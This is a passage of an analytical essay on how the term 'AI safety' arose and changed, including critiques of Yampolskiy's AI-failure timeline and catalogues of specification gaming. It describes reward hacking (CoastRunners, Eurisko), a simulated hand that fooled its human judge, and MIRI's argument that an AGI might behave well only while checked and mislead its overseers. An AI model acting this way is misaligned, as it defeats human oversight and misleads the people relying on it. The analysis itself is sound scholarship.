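The paper then turns these into problems that researchers can work on. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalize the robot by the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state *s*ᵢ and its starting state *s*₀. But the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That fails too if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing could mean dropping it.

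Some statistical methods for handling distributional shift already existed. Suppose engineers train a speech recogniser on one mix of speakers, *p*₀, and release it to another, *p*\*. If only the mix changes, and the right transcription of a given recording stays the same, they can weight each training recording *x* by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). If people with a certain accent make up 1 percent of the training recordings and 20 percent of the users, each of their recordings gets a weight of 20. With very few such recordings, the weights become huge and the estimate unreliable. The engineers also can't test the assumption that only the mix has changed, so the system may fail without anyone noticing. Amodei and colleagues suggest an experiment in which researchers train a recogniser on a standard dataset so that it can detect when its transcriptions of noisy or accented speech are uncertain.

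A machine learning researcher could run that experiment without holding any view about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary and likely to make the discussion speculative. Their colleague Chris Olah made the same point on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). The paper's writers worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, which helped the term spread. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the paper's five problems to introduce safety, although it noted that a later survey had added monitoring and effects on society.

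### Krueger's account and Yampolskiy's

In *Alignment and safety part one* (2026), Krueger cites this paper as an example of the broadening that he thinks was meant to make worries about extinction respectable. He was close to these events; Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed comments on their draft.

Krueger's account and Yampolskiy's can both be true. Yampolskiy says he named a field in 2010, and Krueger explains why a group chose that name five years later. The accounts conflict only over Yampolskiy's claim that he also made the term popular.

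If the term spread from Yampolskiy, its first adopters should have cited him or used his longer phrase, as MIRI did in its 2014 web address. If Krueger is right, people who had written "Friendly AI" or "beneficial AI" should have switched within a year or two and discussed in private letters how the names sounded to outsiders.

The public documents fit Krueger's timing better. MIRI was still writing about Friendly AI in 2013, and the Future of Life Institute changed its wording between January and October 2015. MIRI's newsletter also shows that at least one organisation had been thinking about which names put researchers off.

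There is less evidence about motive. In the interview, Amodei traced his interest to speech recognisers that failed on unfamiliar accents and to Google's photo software, which had labelled people of color as gorillas. He also said that the stakes would rise as systems grew more powerful, but he seems to have cared about ordinary failures for their own sake. Funding did connect the two concerns, since a Future of Life Institute grant supported his co-author Paul Christiano. Emails from the people who organised the conference and wrote the call for grant proposals would be better evidence of why they chose the name than a recollection eleven years later.

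### "Alignment" and "existential safety"

Krueger says the broadening partly succeeded, which created a new difficulty. When he joined the UK's AI Safety Institute, his fellow research director Yarin Gal used the label "AI safety" for himself, but not "AI existential safety", a term that people worried about extinction had popularised to keep their subject separate. Future of Life Institute's *AI Activities* records a similar adjustment in July 2018, when Musk gave another $2 million for a second round of "AI safety grants", this time focused on "AGI safety".

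"AI alignment" was the more successful replacement. Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay, and Yudkowsky was using "AI alignment" by 2016. By January 2017 he had given his reason on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. He thought "AI safety" made good behaviour sound like an extra that engineers could add later, and pointed out that nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety". The name spread further in 2018, when Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in April and the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, opened in July. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" and was more specific to the risk of extinction.

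The new term, "alignment", soon became ambiguous too. Yudkowsky used it for everything involved in making advanced AI turn out well. Christiano used it more narrowly for getting an AI to try to do what its operators want, which he later called "intent alignment". Companies now also use it for making chatbots more helpful. A researcher recently told Krueger that he did "just" alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier.

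### Has the meaning crept?

Others complained that "AI safety" had come to cover too much. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) applies an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that words for harm tend to widen in meaning. In the 1970s "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. People later applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act (which Haslam calls vertical creep), and to new kinds of behaviour and new settings, such as shunning a colleague at work (horizontal creep).

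Fearnley and Habli compare the broadened use of "AI safety" with a definition from safety science, Leveson's field. Under that definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. What counts as acceptable is a value judgement that depends on the industry and the use. The harm is usually direct and physical, such as burns or broken bones, but it can also be severe psychological injury. The same idea underlies IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions.

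Compared with this, they argue, AI safety has spread horizontally to include systemic injustice and the risk of human extinction. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute listed a system's influence on democracy and systemic discrimination among its "safety-relevant properties". The term has also spread vertically to include milder harm to health, such as the anxiety or emotional dependence that a chatbot might cause.

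One benefit of using "AI safety" broadly is that a company writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, has to spell out which harms it means. One drawback is that people quarrel over what belongs in the field. After the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine making the US workplace safety regulator responsible for discrimination and layoffs too.

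Some researchers avoid the dispute by narrowing their scope. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) cites the IEC definition but covers only AI components whose unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour causes immediate technical harm.

To show that the term "AI safety" has crept, Fearnley and Habli need to show that its early users meant something narrower. The best objection to their argument is that Hibbard in 2003 and Yampolskiy in 2011 were already using the term to write about machines that might outstrip human control, not in the sense of IEC 61508. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, likewise say that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase. If so, extinction was part of the subject from the start, and everyday harms were added later. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general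 with AI safety, but that comparison doesn't show that the meaning of "AI safety" has changed.

Extinction would kill everyone, which is surely harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk includes the loss of human agency and of the ability to create anything of value. That is a fair point if people survive without control, but it does not make mass death a new kind of harm. Their argument is stronger for discrimination and mild distress, which safety engineers had mostly ignored or treated as secondary.

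### The case for the broadest definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a broad definition of AI safety, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare it with two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to disasters that future systems might cause, and the Engineering Conception limits it to the methods of safety engineering.

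They suggest that a definition should serve two purposes, explaining why the work that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together and helping to reduce harm.

On the first, they point out that most technical research uses existing models and applies to many kinds of risk. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text, and a field that studied only the instructions would miss the common cause. The engineering definition would exclude both philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power and proposals to license large models.

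On the second, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one for each definition. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The other two do the same but rule out some projects in advance, so they will probably prevent less harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on bias and on catastrophe should appear at the same conferences.

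They expect some readers to worry that work on catastrophes would lose out. They answer that this work would no longer get priority automatically but would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not.

The weakness in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument for merging the fields is that it assumes the first community can do what the definition asks. That community ranks every project correctly by stipulation, so communities that work under an extra restriction can hardly do better. Real funders have to compare a biased hiring program, which has known victims, with a disaster that has never happened and whose probability nobody can measure. They may well favour the harm they can see. A separate field is one way to protect work on unprecedented disasters, much as aviation keeps a separate system for near misses. To show that merging the fields would reduce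 harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would need evidence about how funders and editors behave. Their argument about what unites the research does not have this problem.

### Britain and America rename their institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute after the surge of government interest in 2023, and in 2025 both dropped "safety" from the name. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the institute's 2024 list had included biased outputs. In June the US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

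Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests had conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss widely held fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks early safety work on language models had made this easier because much of it dealt with racial and gender bias. He says the attack led to "some rebranding as 'AI security'", but offers no documents from either government to show that it caused these particular changes.

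The British change took bias out of the institute's remit, which reversed part of the expansion that Fearnley and Habli describe. The new official name also put more emphasis on attackers and misuse, which Amodei and colleagues had treated as separate from accidents.

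## The 2016 timeline of AI failures and the argument built on it

Yampolskiy published his timeline in October 2016, a few months after Amodei and colleagues set out safety problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Yampolskiy was interested in existing systems mainly as a guide to later ones. In their paper, he and Spellchecker list past AI failures and argue that future ones will be more frequent and more serious, until a superintelligent system makes a mistake that nobody can correct. The same paper contains Yampolskiy's claim to have coined "AI safety".

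### Sixteen failures and three rules

The timeline consists of sixteen one-line entries, paraphrased here:

| Year | What failed |
|---|---|
| 1959 | The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, could not solve real-world problems |
| 1982 | A program for making discoveries found out how to cheat |
| 1983 | An early warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack |
| 2010 | Share-trading software caused a sudden market crash |
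| 2011 | A digital assistant heard "call me an ambulance" and began calling the user Ambulance |
| 2013 | Image recognition networks saw objects in patterns of noise |
| 2015 | An email program wrote inappropriate replies |
| 2015 | A factory robot grabbed and killed a man |
| 2015 | Image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas |
| 2015 | A content filter let adult material through |
| 2016 | A program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes showed racial bias |
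| 2016 | Characters in a video game designed superweapons that the makers had not authorised |
| 2016 | A patrol robot ran into a child |
| 2016 | A champion-level Go program lost a game |
| 2016 | A self-driving car had a fatal accident |
| 2016 | A Twitter chatbot became abusive |

Yampolskiy chose these cases by three rules. He included only failures of "intended intelligence", in which a system fails at the task it was meant to perform intelligently. The Therac-25 would not qualify, because its faults were ordinary programming errors. He listed only the first example of each kind of failure, and he left out failures caused by hacking or other deliberate acts.

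Several entries fit these rules badly. The factory robot is hard to distinguish from the older industrial robot accidents that Yampolskiy excluded in the same paper on the grounds that the machines' intelligence had not caused them. The lost game of Go was one of five that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in March 2016, and AlphaGo won the other four. Programs had been losing board games to people for decades, so this loss was a first only if champion-level Go is a separate category. Yampolskiy also counted the same match as a success, since his list of AI breakthroughs earlier in the paper ends with a Go program beating the world champion in 2016.

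At least two entries involve deliberate interference. Microsoft apologised for its Twitter chatbot, Tay, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Scott and Yampolskiy later classified the market crash of 2010 as partly malicious because some traders had placed orders to mislead other traders' software.

The rule against deliberate causes is also odd for this paper. Yampolskiy thought the most dangerous AI would be one somebody had made malevolent on purpose, and that a safety mechanism that cannot resist malicious people does not work at all. But the rule probably excludes few cases. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, went through the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and found some malicious intent in eight. In three of these, people had manipulated software into showing offensive content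 or producing hate speech. Two were hacks, and one was a fake recording of a public official. Williams and Yampolskiy blamed the software itself for the other two, in which video game characters exploited a bug to overpower players and Wikipedia bots fought over edits.

### Testing the "exponential trend"

Yampolskiy writes that his timeline has "an exponential trend". A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals. The running total of his entries was one in 1959 and reached two in 1982, four in 2010, eight in 2015 and sixteen in 2016, so the doublings took 23 years, 28 years, five years and one year. No single rate of growth fits these figures. Ten of the sixteen entries come from the last two years, and none come from the years between 1983 and 2010.

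He may have meant only that the entries become much more frequent, which is true. But that could happen even if AI were becoming more reliable. The number of failures that a collector finds for a given year is roughly

*n* = *u* × *f* × *c*

where *u* is how much people used AI that year, *f* is how often it failed per use, and *c* is the chance that the collector heard about a failure. Suppose that over ten years use grew a hundredfold and the failure rate halved. There would be 50 times as many failures. If the collector was also ten times as likely to hear about a recent failure as about one from a decade ago, the list would show 500 times as many, for a technology that had become twice as reliable.

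Yampolskiy's sources suggest that *c* was much higher for recent years. Nine of the ten entries from 2015 and 2016 link to news stories, and the tenth links to a Google blog. He also thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for suggesting examples. People who answered such a request in 2016 were likely to think of things they had just read about.

The long gap before 2010 is also weak evidence that AI failures were rare then. Yampolskiy notes that spam filters block important emails, satellite navigation gives wrong directions and machine translation garbles sentences. People were using all three well before 2010, but none has an entry in the timeline. His list of breakthroughs begins with the driverless car race that the US military's research agency held in 2004. The race could equally have been listed as a failure, because no car finished it.

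Because the timeline includes only the first example of each kind of failure, it cannot show how often AI fails. At most, it shows how quickly people noticed new kinds of failure, and even that depends on how finely the collector divides failures into kinds. Yampolskiy treated racist image tags and racist predictions about offenders as two kinds, but someone else might have treated them as one.

He also expected failures to become more serious, but the timeline does not show that either. The false alarm of 1983 came closest to causing mass deaths. The cases from 2015 and 2016 include two deaths, but also a loss at a board game and a fault inside a video game.

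In July 2020, Yampolskiy published a popular version of the paper in Mind Matters, titled *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*. He added four entries: a story-writing program from 1977, a medical program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk, an AI that won a game without completing the course, and a beauty contest judge that marked down contestants with dark skin. He still called the trend exponential, and added that it implicitly reflected events such as the "AI winter", a period when funding and interest in AI collapsed. The AI winter could account for part of the 27-year gap after 1983, but not all of it.

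None of the twenty entries is later than 2016. Yampolskiy must have stopped updating the list, since he and Scott collected dozens of cases from 2016 to 2019 for another paper. The drop to zero after 2016 reflects how the list was compiled, and much of the steep rise before it probably does too.

The prediction may still be right. If people use AI more and it stays about as reliable, there will be more failures. But Yampolskiy predicted that failures would increase in proportion to AI's capability, and his list includes no measure of capability or use.

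### Was it the first data set of AI failures?

The academic version came out in *Foresight*, a journal of futures studies, in November 2018. In the abstract, Yampolskiy repeats the prediction and calls the paper "a first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures". Scott and Yampolskiy say that by then the timeline had grown to several dozen failures, with both frequency and severity rising exponentially.

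Yampolskiy may well have been the first to publish a dated list of AI failures in an academic journal, but he was not the first to collect such failures in public. Neumann's RISKS forum had been collecting computer failures since 1985, though not specifically those of AI. In 2006 AI researchers held a symposium on "What Went Wrong and Why", and Yampolskiy's 2020 article cites reports of it. The 2016 paper also links to an earlier page on the web forum LessWrong whose address contains the words "examples of AIs behaving badly".

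The 2016 version was also less structured than the term "data set" suggests. Each entry has a year, a sentence and a reference, with no separate record of the developer, place, cause or harm, so a reader could not search the list for every medical failure or every death. The link for the market crash wrongly leads to an article about the program that predicts reoffending, although Yampolskiy gives a correct link earlier in the paper. Even so, the AI Incident Database later started partly from links he had gathered.

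### What the codes for Tay and Uber mean

Scott and Yampolskiy tried to add some of this missing information in 2019. They gave each failure a set of short codes on four dimensions:

- **Consequences.** The codes combine who was affected (an individual, a corporation or a community) with the type of effect (physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural).
- **Agency.** An accidental failure is one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A negligent failure is one that somebody could have foreseen but did not. An intentional failure is deliberate but not malicious, while a malicious one is meant to do damage.
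- **Preventability.** People could have prevented the failure trivially, with some difficulty, with great difficulty or not at all.
- **Lifecycle stage.** The fault entered at the concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning stage.

Scott and Yampolskiy use "accidental" more narrowly than Leveson, who counted car crashes as accidents even though everybody knows some will happen. They wanted to separate failures that developers could have foreseen from those they could not.

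Tay and a fatal crash involving an Uber test car show how the codes work.

| Dimension | Tay | Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | CYS: social, affecting a community | CIP: physical, affecting an individual |
| Agency | AA: accidental | AN: negligent |
| Preventability | PS: preventable with some difficulty | PS: preventable with some difficulty |
| Lifecycle stage | LC/LD: concept or design | LT: testing |

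Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter and began posting racist tweets within hours. Scott and Yampolskiy coded this failure as accidental, which implies that Microsoft could not reasonably have foreseen it. That is debatable, because many people would expect strangers on the internet to try to corrupt a chatbot that copies them. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight about this one, which sounds closer to Scott and Yampolskiy's definition of negligence. The coding also leaves out the users' malice, even though Scott and Yampolskiy coded the 2010 market crash as both accidental and malicious.

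The Uber crash is a better test because investigators later published a detailed account. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that on the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A human operator was in the car to take over if the system made a mistake. Scott and Yampolskiy, relying on a news report from May 2018, attributed the crash to software that had dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm. The ride had been jerky because the software reacted to too many false alarms.

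The safety board reached its conclusions in November 2019, after Scott and Yampolskiy had written their paper. NTSB investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The investigators also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from relying on automation. According to FenderBender's *Uber Driver Found Responsible for Fatal Crash* (2019), the board also found that Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and had not equipped the system to recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks.

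"Negligent" still fits, but the code does not show whether it applies to the operator, the engineers or the managers who supervised them. "Testing" looks wrong because this dimension is for the stage at which the fault entered, and leaving out pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks is a design fault, even though Uber was testing the car when it crashed. The supervision of operators arguably belongs under operation. Scott and Yampolskiy coded a fatal Tesla crash differently, as accidental, preventable only with great difficulty and introduced during development. They mention that the Tesla had prompted its driver to take over, but do not otherwise explain the difference.

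Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge "an unavoidable degree of subjective variability" in judging agency and preventability. This variability could be measured by having several people code the same cases separately and comparing their answers, but they report no such test. The Uber case suggests that they should have listed lifecycle stage as subjective too. It also shows how much the coding depends on the source, because they were working from a news story and the official investigation took another year and a half.

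Deciding what counted as a failure was subjective too. Scott and Yampolskiy began with Leveson's definition, in which a system fails when it does not perform its expected function. They then included Chinese software that removes mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre from social media. They admit the software does what its makers intended, but call it a failure because many Western observers would consider the consequences harmful. By that standard, a failure is any use of AI that the person compiling the list thinks is bad for society.

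Scott and Yampolskiy hoped the codes would help people choose how to respond to failures, but they did not recommend a response for any category. Two years later, Williams and Yampolskiy turned from classifying failures to rating systems before they fail. They drew on the normal accident theory of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that serious accidents are inevitable in a system whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly linked that a fault spreads quickly.

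Williams and Yampolskiy therefore score, from 1 to 5, how tightly an AI is connected to other parts of a system and how complex the interactions are. They also ask how soon the AI's output takes effect, how easily operators can see what is happening, how closely they watch and whether they can correct a mistake. The answers describe the Uber crash better than a single code for its cause would. The car's decisions took effect almost at once, and the one person who could correct them was looking at her phone.

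### From a failed X to the end of the world

Yampolskiy argues from the timeline to superintelligence in four steps. He first generalises that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He then argues that AGI will inherit the failures of all narrow AIs, systems that each handle one kind of task. Next, he expects failures to become more frequent and severe as AI becomes more capable. Finally, he argues that a single failure of a superintelligent system could leave nobody in a position to fix it.

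The timeline supports a modest version of the first step, that many kinds of AI have failed at their intended tasks. It cannot show that every AI will, because a system that never failed could not have got onto the list. A better argument comes from probability. If a system has a fixed chance *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *N* uses is

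1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For any *p* above zero, this probability approaches 1 as *N* grows. With a one-in-a-million chance per use, it is about 63 percent after a million uses and over 99 percent after five million.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. A system that is used a thousand times a day, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing at each use, would run for about 2,700 years on average before its first failure. Yampolskiy's advice to anyone whose security system has not failed yet is to "just wait longer", so no observation could prove him wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a good reply from Shrivastava and colleagues, who study industrial accidents: "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident is likely to happen only after people have stopped using the system.

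One of the breakthroughs Yampolskiy lists, a 2007 program that plays perfect checkers, may also be a counterexample. It cannot lose unless something goes wrong with the program or the computer running it. Yampolskiy could defend the generalisation he drew from the timeline by answering that every program has bugs, attackers can hack it and hardware breaks. But he would then be counting ordinary bugs and hacking, which his rules excluded from the timeline.

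Most of the predictions he makes from this generalisation are unlikely to be wrong, such as that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny and that a Mars robot will misjudge the ground and fall into a crater. He does not say how often such failures will happen. He also predicts that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not. This prediction is more informative because it concerns the kind of mistake, and a colleague checking the diagnosis may not be looking for that kind.

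The second step depends on calling AGI a "superset" of all narrow AIs. A machine that can do every task has more tasks to fail at, and its failures might combine in new ways. But it need not do each task the way the narrow systems did, or make the same mistakes. The assistant that started calling its user Ambulance failed because it understood too little about language and emergencies, and a more general system would be less likely to make that mistake. The timeline includes no AGI, so it cannot show which failures generality would add or remove.

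The third step rests on a confusion between what a system can do and what people let it control. The machine behind the false alarm of 1983 was far less capable than AlphaGo, which played a board game, but it was used to detect nuclear attacks. Williams and Yampolskiy write that the harm current AI can do is limited by the power people put directly in its control. A superintelligence might be able to gain power that nobody had given it, in which case capability would matter more. Yampolskiy and Fox had argued this in their earlier paper, but the timeline provides no further evidence for it.

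The final step is the most important, but the list cannot support it, because people recovered from every failure it records, apart from the individual victims. No list of past failures could include one that left no survivors. Yampolskiy relies instead on a comparison with computer security. After a break-in, the owners usually lose some money or data and then repair the system. Software companies also let volunteers test nearly finished programs and report faults. He thinks neither approach would work for a superintelligence, because the first serious fault might put it beyond anyone's control.

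Yampolskiy introduces his list of failures with the saying that those who cannot learn from history are doomed to repeat it, but he later writes that with AGI "learning from failure is not an option". In his view, a catalogue can help people improve narrow AI and serve as a warning that AI fails, but people cannot use it to learn to control a superintelligence by trial and error.

He also overstates how sharp the difference is. He says that people will either have a safe and controlled superintelligence or not have one, but in his conclusion he says that the best anyone can achieve is a "probabilistically safe system", which means that safety comes in degrees. Reducing the chance of catastrophe would be worth a great deal, even if nobody could reduce it to zero.

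In 2011 Yampolskiy had suggested that governments might ban research likely to lead to AGI. By 2016 he thought such a ban could not work, because computers were becoming so cheap that a small team might build AGI in a garage. He preferred people to stick to narrow AI, which he believed could provide most of the benefits. His timeline supports this advice better than it supports the rest of his argument, because the advice concerns the kind of systems he had listed.

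### One scale of accidents?

In 2017 Lee Sharkey, who later studied the inner workings of neural networks, proposed that people worried about catastrophe should talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents". He took the definition of an accident from Amodei and colleagues and placed small and large cases on one scale with no upper limit. Near the bottom were crashes of self-driving cars and a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner. Far above them was a superintelligence that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because somebody carelessly gave it that goal.

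His reasons were partly tactical. He thought "AI risk" made people imagine extinction, so sceptics rejected the phrase even if they worried about car crashes and biased software. If everyone talked about accidents, the two sides would disagree only about how bad an accident could get. Officials could discuss the worst cases without ridicule, and newcomers could start with a familiar crash and reason in small steps to a misdirected superintelligence. Sharkey also pointed out that engineers talk about preventing car accidents and bridge collapses, not about "car risk", so it is clear which event they must design against.

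Sharkey's proposal is written evidence that at least one person openly recommended the kind of tactical wording Krueger remembers, but it came too late to explain why the name "AI safety" spread in 2015.

Some readers feared that people would agree with Sharkey only in words. AI researchers might say they supported preventing accidents but mean only that cars should not crash. University departments might relabel ordinary robotics as safety research to get money, much as chemists had relabelled their work as nanotechnology. Sharkey thought AGI safety would be worse off on its own, because many people disliked the subject and would be less willing to fund it separately.

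A more basic objection was that "accident" sounds like a single departure from a system's normal behaviour. One critic argued that the danger from advanced AI lies in the normal behaviour itself, because nobody knows how to write a specification that a very capable system could safely follow completely. Sharkey answered that his definition covers any poor design, not only bugs.

He was right about the word. The robot that cooks the cat is an accident caused by faulty requirements, and Leveson and Turner had traced most computer-related accidents to such requirements. But the critic was also claiming that every specification now known would go wrong in a sufficiently capable machine. Small accidents cannot establish this, because they show only that particular specifications were bad.

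In August 2014, MIRI had given reasons to doubt that AGI safety is just narrow AI safety on a larger scale. It accepted that AGI would have many ordinary problems in an extreme form. For example, engineers already cannot test a complex autonomous machine in every situation it might meet. Testing AGI would be harder still, because people would keep finding new uses for it that nobody could fully describe beforehand.

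MIRI was more concerned about behaviour that ordinary software does not show. To solve real-world problems, an AGI would need a model of the world, including the people who built it. It might then work out that it could achieve its goals more easily if they believed it was safe, and choose actions that made it look safer than it was. It would not need to feel hostile or have any human reason to lie.

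A programmer might try to prevent this by forbidding the machine to communicate anything it believes to be false. MIRI pointed out that the machine could still mislead people by leaving things out or making statements that were only literally true. The institute also warned that a system's harmless early behaviour may be a poor guide to its later behaviour. A system trained to make people smile may begin by being pleasant, then find some other way to produce smiles once it becomes more powerful.

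For anyone compiling a catalogue, this is the most serious objection to learning from small failures, because a catalogue depends on somebody noticing that a system has failed. If a system behaved well whenever people were checking it, there would be nothing to record until it stopped behaving well, and a long period without incidents would be falsely reassuring.

MIRI's alternative was to study mathematical models of idealised agents and to develop better ways of checking software. MIRI acknowledged that even a formal proof would be only strong evidence of safety, because the proof's assumptions might not hold for a real machine. Nobody had an AGI in 2014 to check those assumptions against, so the theory also relied on extrapolation.

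Some narrow failures may still be useful guides to how AGI could fail. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that certain present-day failures closely resemble ones AGI could produce, and single out systems that exploit their reward or escape the environment meant to contain them. This claim is more selective than Yampolskiy's from 2016. We can probably learn little about superintelligence from spam filters that block important emails, even from many such cases.

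Even deception has a simple precedent, in an experiment published in 2009 that Scott and Yampolskiy mention. Robots had to tell food from poison and could signal to each other with blue lights. Over many generations, they evolved behaviour that resembled mimicry and dishonesty in animals. They misled other robots, not human inspectors, and nothing suggests they understood what they were doing. But researchers could watch the behaviour develop and repeat the experiment, which they cannot do with a superintelligence or a news story about a chatbot.

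## Lists of AI systems that exploited their stated goals

Many AI failures happen in experiments, where they harm nobody and often amuse the experimenters. From 2015 onwards, people listed these cases separately from crashes and abusive chatbots. Most are examples of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Similarly, a student who copies a classmate's homework hands in the right answers without learning the material. When the objective is a reward that a system learns to maximise, researchers also call specification gaming "reward hacking".

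### The CoastRunners boat race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. They trained a program (the agent) to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game, using reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. Players usually try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers used the points as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

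The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in a large circle timed to knock them over each time they came back. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

Krakovna and colleagues blame poorly designed reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards on the way to its goal. They note that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives each position *s* a value Φ(*s*), such as the distance covered along the course, and pays the agent for each move from *s* to *s*′:

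*F*(*s*, *s*′) = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Over a whole trip, the intermediate values cancel, so the boat earns only the value of its last position minus that of its first. It therefore earns nothing for circling back to its starting point, whereas in CoastRunners every lap of the lagoon earned more points.

This would help only if the agent also had a reward for finishing, and Amodei and Clark mention none. By their account, the points were the goal itself rather than a hint added to the right goal.

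Writing down the right goal can be difficult. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A better specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to forget because a person told to stack the blocks never has to think about them.

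Amodei and Clark suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but systems can exploit feedback too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the person judging it think it had grasped the object.

They also expect such problems to become harder as learning algorithms improve, because a better algorithm is more likely to find an intricate loophole. A weaker agent might never have found the lagoon. This is a reason to expect some failures to grow with capability, as Yampolskiy had predicted.

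### Armstrong's thread and Eurisko

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started the list *Examples of AI's behaving badly* on the web forum LessWrong in July 2015. He wanted past cases that would make people think about how AI could misbehave. He set no formal test for inclusion, and readers added cases in the comments.

One program in his post paused Tetris so that it would never lose. A simulated cyclist rode in tiny circles because its designers rewarded it for moving towards its destination but did not penalise it for moving away. A soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball stayed beside it and vibrated. The cyclist example came from a published paper, and the soccer example came from a personal communication to Stuart Russell.

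Readers contributed their own experiences. One described software that planned school timetables and tried to reduce students' walks between two buildings a kilometre apart. A user had left the cafeteria out of the table of distances, so the program treated its distance from everywhere as zero. By sending everyone through the cafeteria, the program produced a timetable with a calculated walking distance of zero.

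Armstrong's post also included Eurisko, the program behind the 1982 entry in Yampolskiy's timeline. Douglas Lenat built it to discover useful concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it gave each one a numerical "Worth". Lenat noticed that the Worth of one new heuristic kept rising. The heuristic searched for the new concepts with the highest Worth and entered its own name as their creator, so it got credit for other heuristics' discoveries while doing no useful work itself.

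Armstrong's account and the timeline both go back to one article about Eurisko, so they are not independent evidence. A commenter added, without giving a source, that Eurisko had once decided that doing nothing was better than doing something wrong and shut itself down overnight.

Armstrong left most of the checking to readers, and one of them found a mistake that also affects Yampolskiy's timeline. In 2016, players of the video game Elite Dangerous met computer-controlled ships with extremely powerful weapons. The timeline records this as characters designing superweapons. The reader found an explanation from one of the game's programmers and concluded that a networking bug had combined the properties of different weapons. Nothing suggested that the ships had learned to exploit the bug. If the reader is right, the case breaks Yampolskiy's rule that a failure must come from the system's intended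 intelligence.

### First-hand stories from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories about their own experiments. In digital evolution, a computer copies candidate designs with random changes and selects which ones reproduce, often by a score called a fitness function. The organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. The organisers call the collection fact-checked, and everyone behind a selected story at least had to put their name to it as a co-author.

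Some of the stories describe badly chosen fitness functions and bugs that evolution exploited. The others describe solutions that were better than anyone expected or that resemble living things, and these are not failures.

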